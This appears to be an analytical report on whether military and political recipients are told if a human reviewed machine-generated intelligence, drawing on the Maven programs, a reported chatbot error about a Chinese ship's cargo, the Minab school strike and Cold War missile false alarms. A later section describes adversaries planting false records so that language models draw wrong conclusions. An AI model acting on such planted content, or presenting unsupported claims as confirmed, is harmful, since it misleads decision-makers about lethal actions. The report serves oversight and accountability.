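# Telling commanders and leaders whether a human checked machine-generated intelligence

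## How intelligence is produced and which steps machines now perform

Machine-generated intelligence is any report, annotated image or alert for which software did at least one step that a person used to do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies turned to such software because satellites, drones and intercepted communications bring in far more material than their staff can look at. Until recently a person still handled the software's output before it reached the reader, but that is no longer always so. The American National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) turns satellite and aerial images into intelligence. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, disclosed that it was sending out products that had "not been touched by human hands". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported the remarks, in which Whitworth said the readers were combat commanders, the secretary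 of defense and the president.

Anyone about to act on machine-generated intelligence has an interest in knowing whether a person checked it. The answer is rarely a plain yes or no, because intelligence is produced in several steps, and people may do some of them while software does the rest. Nearly all the public evidence comes from American agencies and officials, and other countries may divide the work differently.

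### From the satellite to the commander

The U.S. Air Force divides intelligence work into five stages. Staff plan and direct the effort, collect data, process and exploit it, analyze it and write the product, and disseminate that product. They evaluate the results and take in feedback throughout. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives almost the same list. Terms differ between countries. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, "processing" means all the work of turning information into intelligence, including analysis.

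Suppose the head of US Indo-Pacific Command wants to know whether the bombers at a foreign airfield are still there. Indo-Pacific Command is a combatant command, one of the headquarters that run American operations across a region or in a field such as transport, and its head is a combatant commander.

Collection comes first. A collection manager weighs the commander's request against everyone else's, chooses a satellite that will pass over the airfield at a useful hour, and assigns it the task. NGA (2025), in a guide to its capabilities, describes this as matching ranked requirements to a mix of government and commercial sensors. The next step, processing, turns the satellite's data into a usable image. A radar satellite, for instance, records the echoes of radio pulses, and computers rebuild an image from them. Technicians then correct the image for the shape of the terrain and tie it to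 map coordinates.

Exploitation turns the picture into a statement about what it shows. Traditionally, an imagery analyst opened the file, found the aircraft, counted them and decided what type they were. Important decisions depend on this step. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event, Whitworth said it helps someone who is about to make a decision tell combatants from noncombatants.

The analyst, or a colleague, then asks what the count means. Six bombers today against eight yesterday could be a deployment, an exercise or two aircraft in a hangar for repairs, and choosing among those takes older images, intercepts and reports from human sources. Gathering all that was most of the job. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's AI effort Project Maven, reckoned that staff spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and 97 percent on getting the data together.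 The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes the estimate in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Dissemination means sending the finished product to the people entitled to use it. At NGA, a round-the-clock watch called the National GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) Operations Center evaluates new material and passes it on. Whitworth said in 2024 that imagery analysts and collection staff work on that watch under a senior executive or a military officer on site.

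A collection manager, an imagery analyst, a second analyst and a watch officer might all have handled a report before the commander read it. Each had to look at it to do their part and could notice the previous person's mistakes, so nobody needed to order a separate check. When software takes over a step, it removes one of these human checks, even if it is more accurate than the person was.

### Why one agency serves both commanders and the president

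NGA is both a member of the US intelligence community, which informs national policy, and a Combat Support Agency, a part of the Defense Department that supports forces in the field. Its guide lists three groups of consumers. Warfighters get help with mission planning, targeting and safe navigation. National policymakers get reporting on what adversaries can do and intend to do. First responders get maps and damage assessments after floods or fires, when a lead federal agency requests them.

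Serving both commanders and leaders makes sense because one picture of an airfield can show a commander where the bombers are and show the president whether a rival may be preparing for something. There is little point in collecting it twice, and the same operations center serves both. Demand from senior leaders has also grown. While discussing products with cabinet-level readers in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said the rate of key publications had risen nearly eightfold over three years.

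### Project Maven and its two offshoots

Whitworth (2024) said that NGA had for decades used computer vision to detect objects in images and sometimes to render "automatic findings and text". The push to do this with machine learning began in 2017, when Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the task force behind Project Maven. In machine learning, a program learns from labeled examples what a truck or an aircraft looks like.

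Maven's first subject was drone video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that analysts commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching the feeds for tiny anomalies. Models were meant to go through the feeds and alert an analyst the moment something of interest appeared. According to CSIS, some drones had been filming around the clock with nobody reviewing the footage. CSIS also cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Maven was in operational use by early 2018. Google, an early partner, withdrew that year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

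In 2022 the Pentagon began to split Project Maven in two, and the shared name has caused confusion ever since. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains the difference. NGA Maven is an imagery tool whose models detect and identify objects and send the results to other systems. Maven Smart System is Palantir's software platform, where military staff see such detections alongside readiness reports from friendly units, social media posts and much else.

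The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for Maven Smart System from the split onward. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told NGA to hand over its remaining oversight. The memo also gave the platform until the end of September to become a formal program with its own budget line. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* quotes experts who found the consequences unclear, including for NGA Maven. The Chief Digital and AI Office has since changed its name, and Newsroom America lists it as the Super Intelligence Office from 13 November 2026.

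Published counts of Maven users are inconsistent. In May 2025 Whitworth said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. CSIS attributes 20,000 users to Maven Smart System instead, and infers roughly 80,000 after two doublings from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Officials' counts do not match that growth rate. Stanley testified in May 2026 that Maven Smart System had "over 50 thousand" users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as giving about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, the latest figure. Mazol linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign in which US forces struck some 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

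### What the software does at each step

Software is now used in every step the airfield picture went through. NGA plans a service that will continuously offer collection managers options for tasking satellites. In exploitation, models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live satellite or drone video, and an analyst reviews the label.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now used in analysis. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that Maven Smart System can go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, has said that such models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. For dissemination, Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a function that automatically sends releasable products to partner networks.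 NGA is also building ASPEN, a program to automate production from end to end, including "automated intelligence reporting".

Maven Smart System may also let a detection reach a senior reader without a report in between. Stanley describes it as one shared view for everyone from the forward operator to the president. Public descriptions do not make clear whether a commander using that view sees detections that no analyst has yet validated.

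The volume of data drives this use of machines. NGA receives millions of detections a day, according to Whitworth, and Bredenkamp, the agency's director, told Congress that its intake of data will more than triple by fiscal 2032 (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). Looking at just one million detections for ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or a full day's work for about 350 people. People will never look at most detections unless a program sorts them first.

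Officials describe the benefit almost entirely in time and staff.

| Task | Before | With the new tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a request for a satellite image, in two 2024 exercises | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Whitworth |
| Producing one map, in a set of 7,500 covering Latin America | about 2 months | 20 minutes | Whitworth |
| From sensing a target to engaging it, one unit in one exercise | hours | minutes | Whitworth |
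| Synchronizing targeting in US Central Command's region | weeks | hours | Stanley |
| Staff needed to match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion | more than 2,000 | about 20 | CSIS |

Most of these numbers come from the people who run the programs, and several come from exercises. None of them measures how often the output was right. The only error figure Whitworth gave in the same speech was for maritime safety messages, where automation cut data-entry mistakes by 35 percent. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with progress toward models that match or beat human detection, but gives no figure. A recipient can conclude that machine-made products arrive sooner and in greater number, but the public record does not settle whether they are as reliable as the old ones.

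### The CIA's first AI-generated report

The CIA has raised the same question about written reporting. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported the remark in about those words. Eight days later Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said the report was written "without human involvement". Defense One's account does not support that much stronger claim, since "used AI to generate" could also describe a draft that an officer then corrected line by line.

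Neither outlet gives the report's subject, its sources or the system that wrote it. Neither establishes who read it, whether it went outside the agency, or whether a person checked it first. Ellis's plans for the next few years sound fairly cautious. AI "coworkers" will help draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Within a decade, though, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. The disclosure shows that the CIA is willing to have software write a report, but it is not evidence that the agency sends unchecked reports to the president.

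### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases used in debates about autonomous weapons describe the person's role. They can also describe the person's role in report production, but only for one step at a time.

A human is in the loop when a step cannot finish until a person approves it. For example, an analyst is in the loop if a model labels an aircraft as a bomber and the label goes no further until the analyst confirms it. CSIS describes roughly this arrangement in Maven Smart System, where analysts remain responsible for validating the models' labels.

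A human is on the loop when the machine proceeds unless a supervising person intervenes. For example, software might write a notice whenever the number of bombers at the airfield changes, show it to a watch officer, and send it five minutes later unless the officer stops it. If the officer is busy with something else, the notice still goes out.

When the human is out of the loop, the machine completes the step and nobody has the chance to approve or stop it. NGA's machine-generated products are the clearest public case. Whitworth said that "no human hands" take part in sending them. The agency's label for these products distinguishes machine exploitation from machine dissemination. The distinction matters because a product can have a human in the loop for exploitation but not for dissemination, as when an analyst confirms the six bombers and software then writes and sends the notice unsupervised.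 Bredenkamp stressed that NGA does not intend to give up its analysts (Breaking Defense, 2026).

A person can also be in the loop without really checking anything. Someone who approves 400 labels an hour has nine seconds for each and may never open the image. Human review, in the sense a recipient cares about, means that a named person could see the evidence and change or stop the product before it went out.

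### Three ways the machine can be wrong

The simplest error is a wrong detection, such as when the model draws a box around a transport plane or a plywood decoy and labels it a bomber. An analyst who opens the image has a fair chance of catching the mistake, because the evidence for it is there.

A correct inference from stale data is harder to spot. A model might correctly count six bombers in a satellite image taken on Monday, but the aircraft leave on Tuesday and the commander reads the report on Thursday. Looking at the image again would only confirm the count, so the reviewer has to check the date and ask what could have changed since. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike reportedly based on outdated intelligence killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base. Breaking Defense does not attribute the error to AI and points out that such mistakes happened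 before AI.

The third kind, hallucination, is a false statement that a language model presents as if it had support. For example, a model asked to summarize ten reports on the airfield might write that crews were loading cruise missiles when none of the reports mentions missiles. Because there is no bad image or old date to notice, and the sentence reads like the true ones around it, a reader can catch the error only by checking the ten reports.

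## How false machine output has reached commanders and leaders

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, armed Americans nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had made a mistake about its cargo, CNN reported on 18 September. This is the clearest public case of a false machine finding that started a military operation, but it rests on unnamed sources. Much of what is known about the February strike on an Iranian school also comes from unnamed sources, who disagree about the part software played. The American missile-warning false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are better documented, and in both cases a check against separate evidence stopped the error.

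### The report on the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East appeared to be carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

An analyst at a special operations command had used AI twice to produce the report. The analyst first asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest, using information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of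 these steps.

All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and one other source said that military aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the CNN passage with these attributions.

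Officials found the chatbot's error when they examined the report more closely just before the operation was due to begin. Why they did so is not public. If a routine check caught the mistake, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if somebody happened to ask a good question, there may have been no safeguard at all.

Nobody has confirmed the story on the record, and no official account appears to have followed. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request from the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

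CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot misread a real item on the manifest or made one up. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of classified intercepts suggests that it ran on a government network, though a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

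### An analyst was involved throughout

Whitworth described some NGA products as untouched by human hands. That would not have been true of the ship report, because a person chose the question, accepted the answer, had it formatted and sent it out. But nobody seems to have checked the claim about the cargo before the report reached people who could order a boarding.

Readers needed to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed the identification. A note saying that an analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI would have been accurate but almost useless, because most readers would have taken it to mean that the analyst had done the analysis and used the software to help write it up.

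The fully automated product could even be safer than the ship report. If NGA has tested a model on thousands of airfield images, the model's bomber counts have a known error rate even when no person checks them. An analyst worked on the ship report, but nothing public suggests that anyone had measured how often the chatbot misidentified cargo. An official who trusted the ship report more because a person had handled it could therefore be relying on the riskier product.

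Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying their output. Two AI-assisted reports that look alike may therefore have gone through quite different checks, or one may not have been checked at all.

### What is established about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other death tolls are higher, and Iranian officials give a figure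 of at least 175.

The US government has come close to admitting responsibility but has not done so. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026, summarizing Bloomberg). In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In early July, AP (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. By 23 October, the Pentagon had still published nothing, although some two dozen Democratic senators had demanded the findings.

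The New York Times (2026) spoke to people briefed on the investigation's early results in March and gives the best account of them. The school building had once belonged to the neighboring Revolutionary Guards naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two. Satellite images also showed new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed Central Command data that still labeled the building a military target, and officers there used it to create the coordinates for the strike.

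At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

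Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases also carried more general warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If this account and the Los Angeles Times report are both right, commanders could have known that the entry was old but had no way of seeing the note that showed it was wrong.

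A routine check might have caught this. Officers are supposed to update old DIA data with NGA imagery, and an optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it here. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg's reporting links their absence to staff cuts, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the cut at Central Command was from ten people to one.

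Investigators have probably not learned everything they could from the strike. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the failures needed longer study because they went back years.

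### Did AI contribute to the strike?

In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistaken strike on a school in Iran, which they attributed to ordinary human error in wartime. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign gave Albergotti (2026) much the same account for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

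Bloomberg's later investigation complicates that. Its sources, who took part in the internal review, said that Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to Erfan's summary, some had expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

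These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People were responsible both for the outdated record and for approving the strike. If Bloomberg's sources are right, software then passed the outdated record on, and its recommendation may have reassured staff even though it contained no new information about the building. The software would then have contributed to the strike, though in a smaller role than choosing a school as a target. The evidence for that role comes from unnamed sources describing a review that the Pentagon has not released, so it is alleged rather than established.

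Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still cannot correct an entry in the military's authoritative databases. Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide on strikes.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

In the United States, false alarms from machines were passed up the chain of command decades before chatbots existed. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated these alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee and published a report in October 1980.

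On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. The attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning system by mistake. Senior officers joined an emergency conference call. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board. Meanwhile, NORAD staff checked the satellites and radars that would have picked up a real attack. None had detected a launch, and the alarm was over within minutes.

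The next false alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But when Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, NORAD's sensors showed no sign of an attack, and the screens at different headquarters did not match.

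The alarm recurred on 6 June, and engineers then traced the fault to a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to test its communication lines, and these had the same form as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip sometimes put a 2 in place of a zero.

Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, describes in his memoir *From the Shadows* how close such a warning came to reaching the president. A military aide, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 220 incoming missiles. Odom soon called back to say there were 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates connects the story with November 1979, but that alarm came during the morning in Washington,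 so a 3 a.m. call fits June 1980 better.

The check worked in both years because the sensors supplied evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Studying the screen more closely in 1979 would not have helped, because the test scenario was designed to look like an attack. The equivalent check for the ship was to go back to the manifest and the intercepts without the chatbot, and for the school it was to look at a recent satellite image. NORAD's staff also knew in advance which sensors to consult and whom to call, and could do both in minutes.

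### How an error gains authority on its way up

A finding tends to lose its qualifications as people pass it on. For example, a chatbot might answer that an item on a ship's manifest "could be consistent with" a part for a centrifuge, a machine used to enrich uranium. An analyst then writes that the ship is probably carrying centrifuge parts, and a staff officer with room for one line on a briefing slide writes "nuclear components aboard". Nobody in this invented example lies, but the commander reads a claim that the chatbot's answer did not support. Whether this happened with the ship report is unknown, because nobody has published the chatbot's answer in that case.

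News coverage of the two recent cases shows how easily a retelling can overstate its source. Ynet's summary attributes both the boarding preparations and the aircraft to all four of CNN's sources, but only two had vouched for each. Slashdot's headline presents one source's remark about almost starting a war as fact. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI for the Minab strike, but the article relies on officials describing an unreleased review that also found old intelligence and staff cuts. These writers could link to the original and were not under the time pressure of a military operation.

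Sometimes the missing caveat is a single fact. In 1979, the missing fact was that the data came from a test. At Minab, if the Los Angeles Times report is right, it was in the analyst's note from 2019, which was kept in a system that the people choosing targets did not use.

The standard format of an intelligence report adds authority that the content may not deserve. The set layout helps busy readers find what they need, and over the years they learn to associate it with trained staff and the usual checks. That was reasonable when producing the layout required someone who knew the job, but a language model can now produce it in seconds from any text. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis of the ship's cargo look like a conventional intelligence product.

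Senior readers also tend to assume that someone below them has done the checking. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The Times compares Minab to this case, which involved old maps and no AI. Software can strengthen the same assumption because people tend to scrutinize a chatbot's results less as they use it more, according to a Wharton finding reported by Defense One (2026).

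### When one claim looks like several

An official who doubts a report will often ask whether anything else supports it. Circular reporting can make the answer misleading. Several reports repeat the same claim, and because each cites a different document, the claim looks independently confirmed.

Suppose that one suspicious ship in a hundred carries nuclear components, and that a report of such components is nine times as likely when they are aboard as when they are not. The odds start at 1 to 99, and a single report raises them to 9 to 99, a chance of about 8 percent. Three independent reports would raise them to 729 to 99, or about 88 percent. But if all three reports repeat one chatbot answer, the chance is still only about 8 percent. An official who mistook them for independent reports would order a boarding in the belief that the chance was 88 percent.

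Chatbots that search government databases make such loops easier to create. Once an analyst files a mistaken report, a colleague who asks another chatbot about the same ship may get an answer based on that report, mistake it for independent confirmation, and write it up. CNN does not say this happened with the Chinese ship, but the report did circulate across the military before anyone found the error.

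Something similar may have happened at Minab. A hurried officer could count the database entry, the staff reviews and Maven's reported recommendation as three reasons for confidence, but there was only one if the reviews and the recommendation both relied on the old label.

### Less time to find the mistake

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds, although planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. The time saved could have gone into checking each target more carefully, but the order for a very large opening attack created pressure to produce more targets instead.

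Questioning a report also becomes harder when people act on it quickly. An analyst who questions a report on the morning it arrives only delays a document, but once a boarding party is getting ready, the analyst has to persuade commanders to stop an operation and will look foolish if the report turns out to be right. The officials who re-examined the ship report did so anyway, but it would be unwise to count on that every time. It would have been easiest to check the cargo before the analyst sent anything.

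Missile warning leaves the least time, since a president might have only minutes to respond to a real attack. Yet the missile-warning staff were the ones who had a separate source of evidence ready. Nobody has described a comparable deadline for the ship, and ships do not move very fast, so a short delay to read the manifest would probably have done little harm.

### Material planted to mislead the machine

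All these errors seem to have been accidents. Nothing public suggests that China planted false information about its ship, or that Iran wanted the school mistaken for a base. But an adversary who knows software processes the evidence first can try to mislead the software.

Much deception in war already targets machines, such as the use of decoy aircraft to fool a satellite's camera. Language models can also be deceived through text. A chatbot that draws on open sources may take in false shipping records, invented news stories or documents written to steer its answer. An adversary can also plant the same falsehood in several places so that it seems to have independent support. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports CNN's observation that analysts have long feared that countries relying on poor or corrupted data could make a "catastrophic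 miscalculation".

This complicates the remedy for Minab. Since the strike, the military has sensibly added more open-source intelligence to its targeting process, because even Iranian business listings included the school. But anyone can edit a listing or put up a website. A government that wanted to protect a missile store could make it look like a school online, and one that wanted to provoke an incident could make a school look like a missile store. Open sources are most useful when they prompt someone to look again, using evidence that is harder to fake, such as a new satellite image.

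Fabrication can also give leaders a reason to reject real evidence. Asked about Minab in July, Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images showing fragments of an American missile at the site could be "AI generated".

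## Why the recipient needs to know whether a human checked the product

Admiral Whitworth disclosed that NGA was sending out products no person had touched. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth said commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know this so that they can assess the product, "possibly ask additional questions", and know the "risk continuum" under which everyone is operating.

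Spelled out, the argument seems to rest on four premises:

1. Review by a person changes how likely a report is to be true.
2. The recipient cannot see from the text whether anyone reviewed it.
3. The recipient answers for the decision.
4. A reviewer is someone the recipient can question.

The first two are enough to show that the information is useful. The other two explain why the person making the decision should have it, not only the agency's quality-control staff.

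### What review adds

Agencies do not publish figures on how much review improves their reports, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose software sends out 100 reports that nobody has reviewed, and 80 of them are true. It then produces another 100 of the same quality, which a person reviews before they go out. The reviewer stops 15 of the 20 false reports but also wrongly stops 8 of the 80 true ones. That leaves 72 true reports and 5 false ones, so 94 percent of the reports that go out are true.

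A recipient who gets both batches and cannot tell them apart has 177 reports, of which 152, or 86 percent, are true. That figure is too high for the unreviewed reports and too low for the reviewed ones. Whether this does harm depends on how sure the recipient wants to be before acting.

| Recipient acts if a report is at least | Recipient who knows which reports a person reviewed | Recipient who cannot tell | Result of not knowing |
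|---|---|---|---|
| 85% likely to be true | acts on the 77 reviewed reports, 5 of them false | acts on all 177, 25 of them false | 20 more actions based on false reports |
| 90% likely to be true | acts on the 77 reviewed reports, 5 of them false | acts on none | 72 true reports go unused |

Without knowing whether a human checked the product, one recipient acts recklessly and the other too cautiously. Their thresholds provide a way to compare the two mistakes. Someone who waits for 90 percent certainty is treating an action based on a false report as nine times as bad as a missed chance to act on a true one. If each correct action counts as a gain of 1 and each mistaken action as a loss of 9, the informed recipient's total is 72 minus 45, or 27, while the uninformed one does nothing and gets zero. At the 85 percent threshold, a mistaken action counts as a loss of about 5.7, and the totals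 are roughly 44 for the informed recipient and 10 for the uninformed one.

For many decisions, knowing whether a human checked the report would change nothing. A commander deciding whether to send a drone for another look might act on a report that is only 50 percent likely to be true, and would use both batches. A commander who required 97 percent would use neither. In this example, knowing about the review matters only when the commander's required likelihood is between 80 and 94 percent.

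The example also assumes that the uninformed recipient knows some of the reports are unreviewed. A minister who has read reviewed reports for years may not know this, and may still assume that 94 percent of the reports are true. With a threshold of 90 percent, that minister would act on all 177 and end up at minus 73, which is worse than throwing every report away. The danger grows as software writes more of the reports. If there were nine unreviewed reports for every one that went to a reviewer, only 81 percent of the reports reaching the minister would be true.

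### What the reader can see, and what readers do when told

Intelligence agencies design their reports so that readers do not have to think about how they were produced. In the UK, senior officials are supposed to take the confidence ratings in a finished assessment at face value. One official interviewed for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) said that a report had gone wrong if the reader needed any skill to interpret it. This suits busy readers, but it relies on somebody having already interpreted the intelligence for them.

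*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) notes that analysts may not know when or how an AI tool helped to generate the findings they build on. In that case, a minister reading the analyst's report cannot know either.

Telling readers whether a human checked a product is useful only if they take notice, and the best public evidence that they do comes from the same UK study, commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Hughes and colleagues gave 16 senior officials a fictional scenario about election security, in which the assessments drew on an imaginary machine-learning system. The officials examined the system's findings much more closely than they would normally examine intelligence. Some wanted to know about the model's past performance and training. All were uncomfortable with output that nobody could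 explain, and they asked for corroboration from other sources. They were more willing to believe that AI had spotted an event than that it had worked out the cause. They saw its findings as a reason to investigate further, but not as enough on their own to justify drastic action.

This was one exercise with no comparison group, and the participants knew researchers were watching. It took place in January 2024, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less reassurance as AI became familiar. Still, the officials did roughly what Whitworth hoped American readers would do.

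Disclosure also has drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues warn that it can overload readers when AI played only a small part, and that details about a tool can lead readers to give its findings too much weight. Most of the people they consulted thought a final product would usually need to say only that AI had been used, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the model's accuracy and allowing for it in the conclusions. That reasoning is persuasive when there is an analyst, but it doesn't justify saying so little in a product that goes straight from the software to the reader, because nobody has made that allowance.

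### Who answers for the decision

In an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, Whitworth described telling combatants from noncombatants as a prerogative of the president, the defense secretary and the combatant commanders. NGA can supply the detection, but these leaders decide what to do about it. One lesson of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, as Hughes and colleagues summarize it, is that decision-makers must fully understand how robust their evidence is. It is hard to see how they could without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

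McMahon, an American intelligence analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard, argues that analysts must stay accountable to decision-makers when they use AI. McMahon proposes adding a sentence to Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US rules for sound analysis, requiring analysts who use generative AI to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

When no human has reviewed a product, no individual has accepted its findings as their own. The agency is still accountable for running the software, and some official is accountable for allowing automatic release, but neither can explain why this particular report lists six bombers on the airfield. The company that made the software may decline responsibility for the data, as Palantir did after the Minab strike. The commander who acts on the claim may be the first person to vouch for it.

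A commander who knows that no analyst has checked the count can still act on it, for example because the bombers are about to leave and there is no time to check. That commander has accepted a risk for a reason and can defend the choice afterwards. A commander who wrongly assumes that an analyst confirmed the count runs the same risk without having chosen it. Blaming the two equally would be unfair, but the harm to the decision is a bigger problem. The commander is often the only person who knows both what the report says and what will happen if it is wrong, and cannot weigh one against the other with a false idea of how reliable the report is.

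### Someone to ask

Whitworth expected recipients to ask additional questions, which somebody has to be able to answer. An analyst who has looked at the airfield may remember details the report left out, such as that a hangar roof half hid the sixth bomber, and can share them with a recipient who calls.

Software is harder to question than an analyst. An image model typically returns a label and a score, and may provide little else. A chatbot will answer any number of follow-up questions, but each answer is newly written text that may have no more support than the original claim. So when nobody has reviewed a product, answering a question about it means finding an analyst to examine the image from the beginning, which might take an hour. A recipient who knows right away that nobody has checked the product can ask for a check while there is still time to do one.

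### People make mistakes too: the Belgrade embassy

Human review can fail badly, as the CIA's mistake in Belgrade during the Kosovo war shows. NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy on 7 May 1999, killing three people and injuring 20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Intelligence System May Face Review* (1999). The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* notes that this was the only target the CIA selected in the campaign.

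George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress that July in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). Intelligence officers had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates. One officer tried to find the building using three maps, none of which showed it, and a technique the US military teaches for locating distant objects. The technique gives only an approximate position and is unsuitable for aiming bombs. The officer picked a building about 300 meters from the right one.

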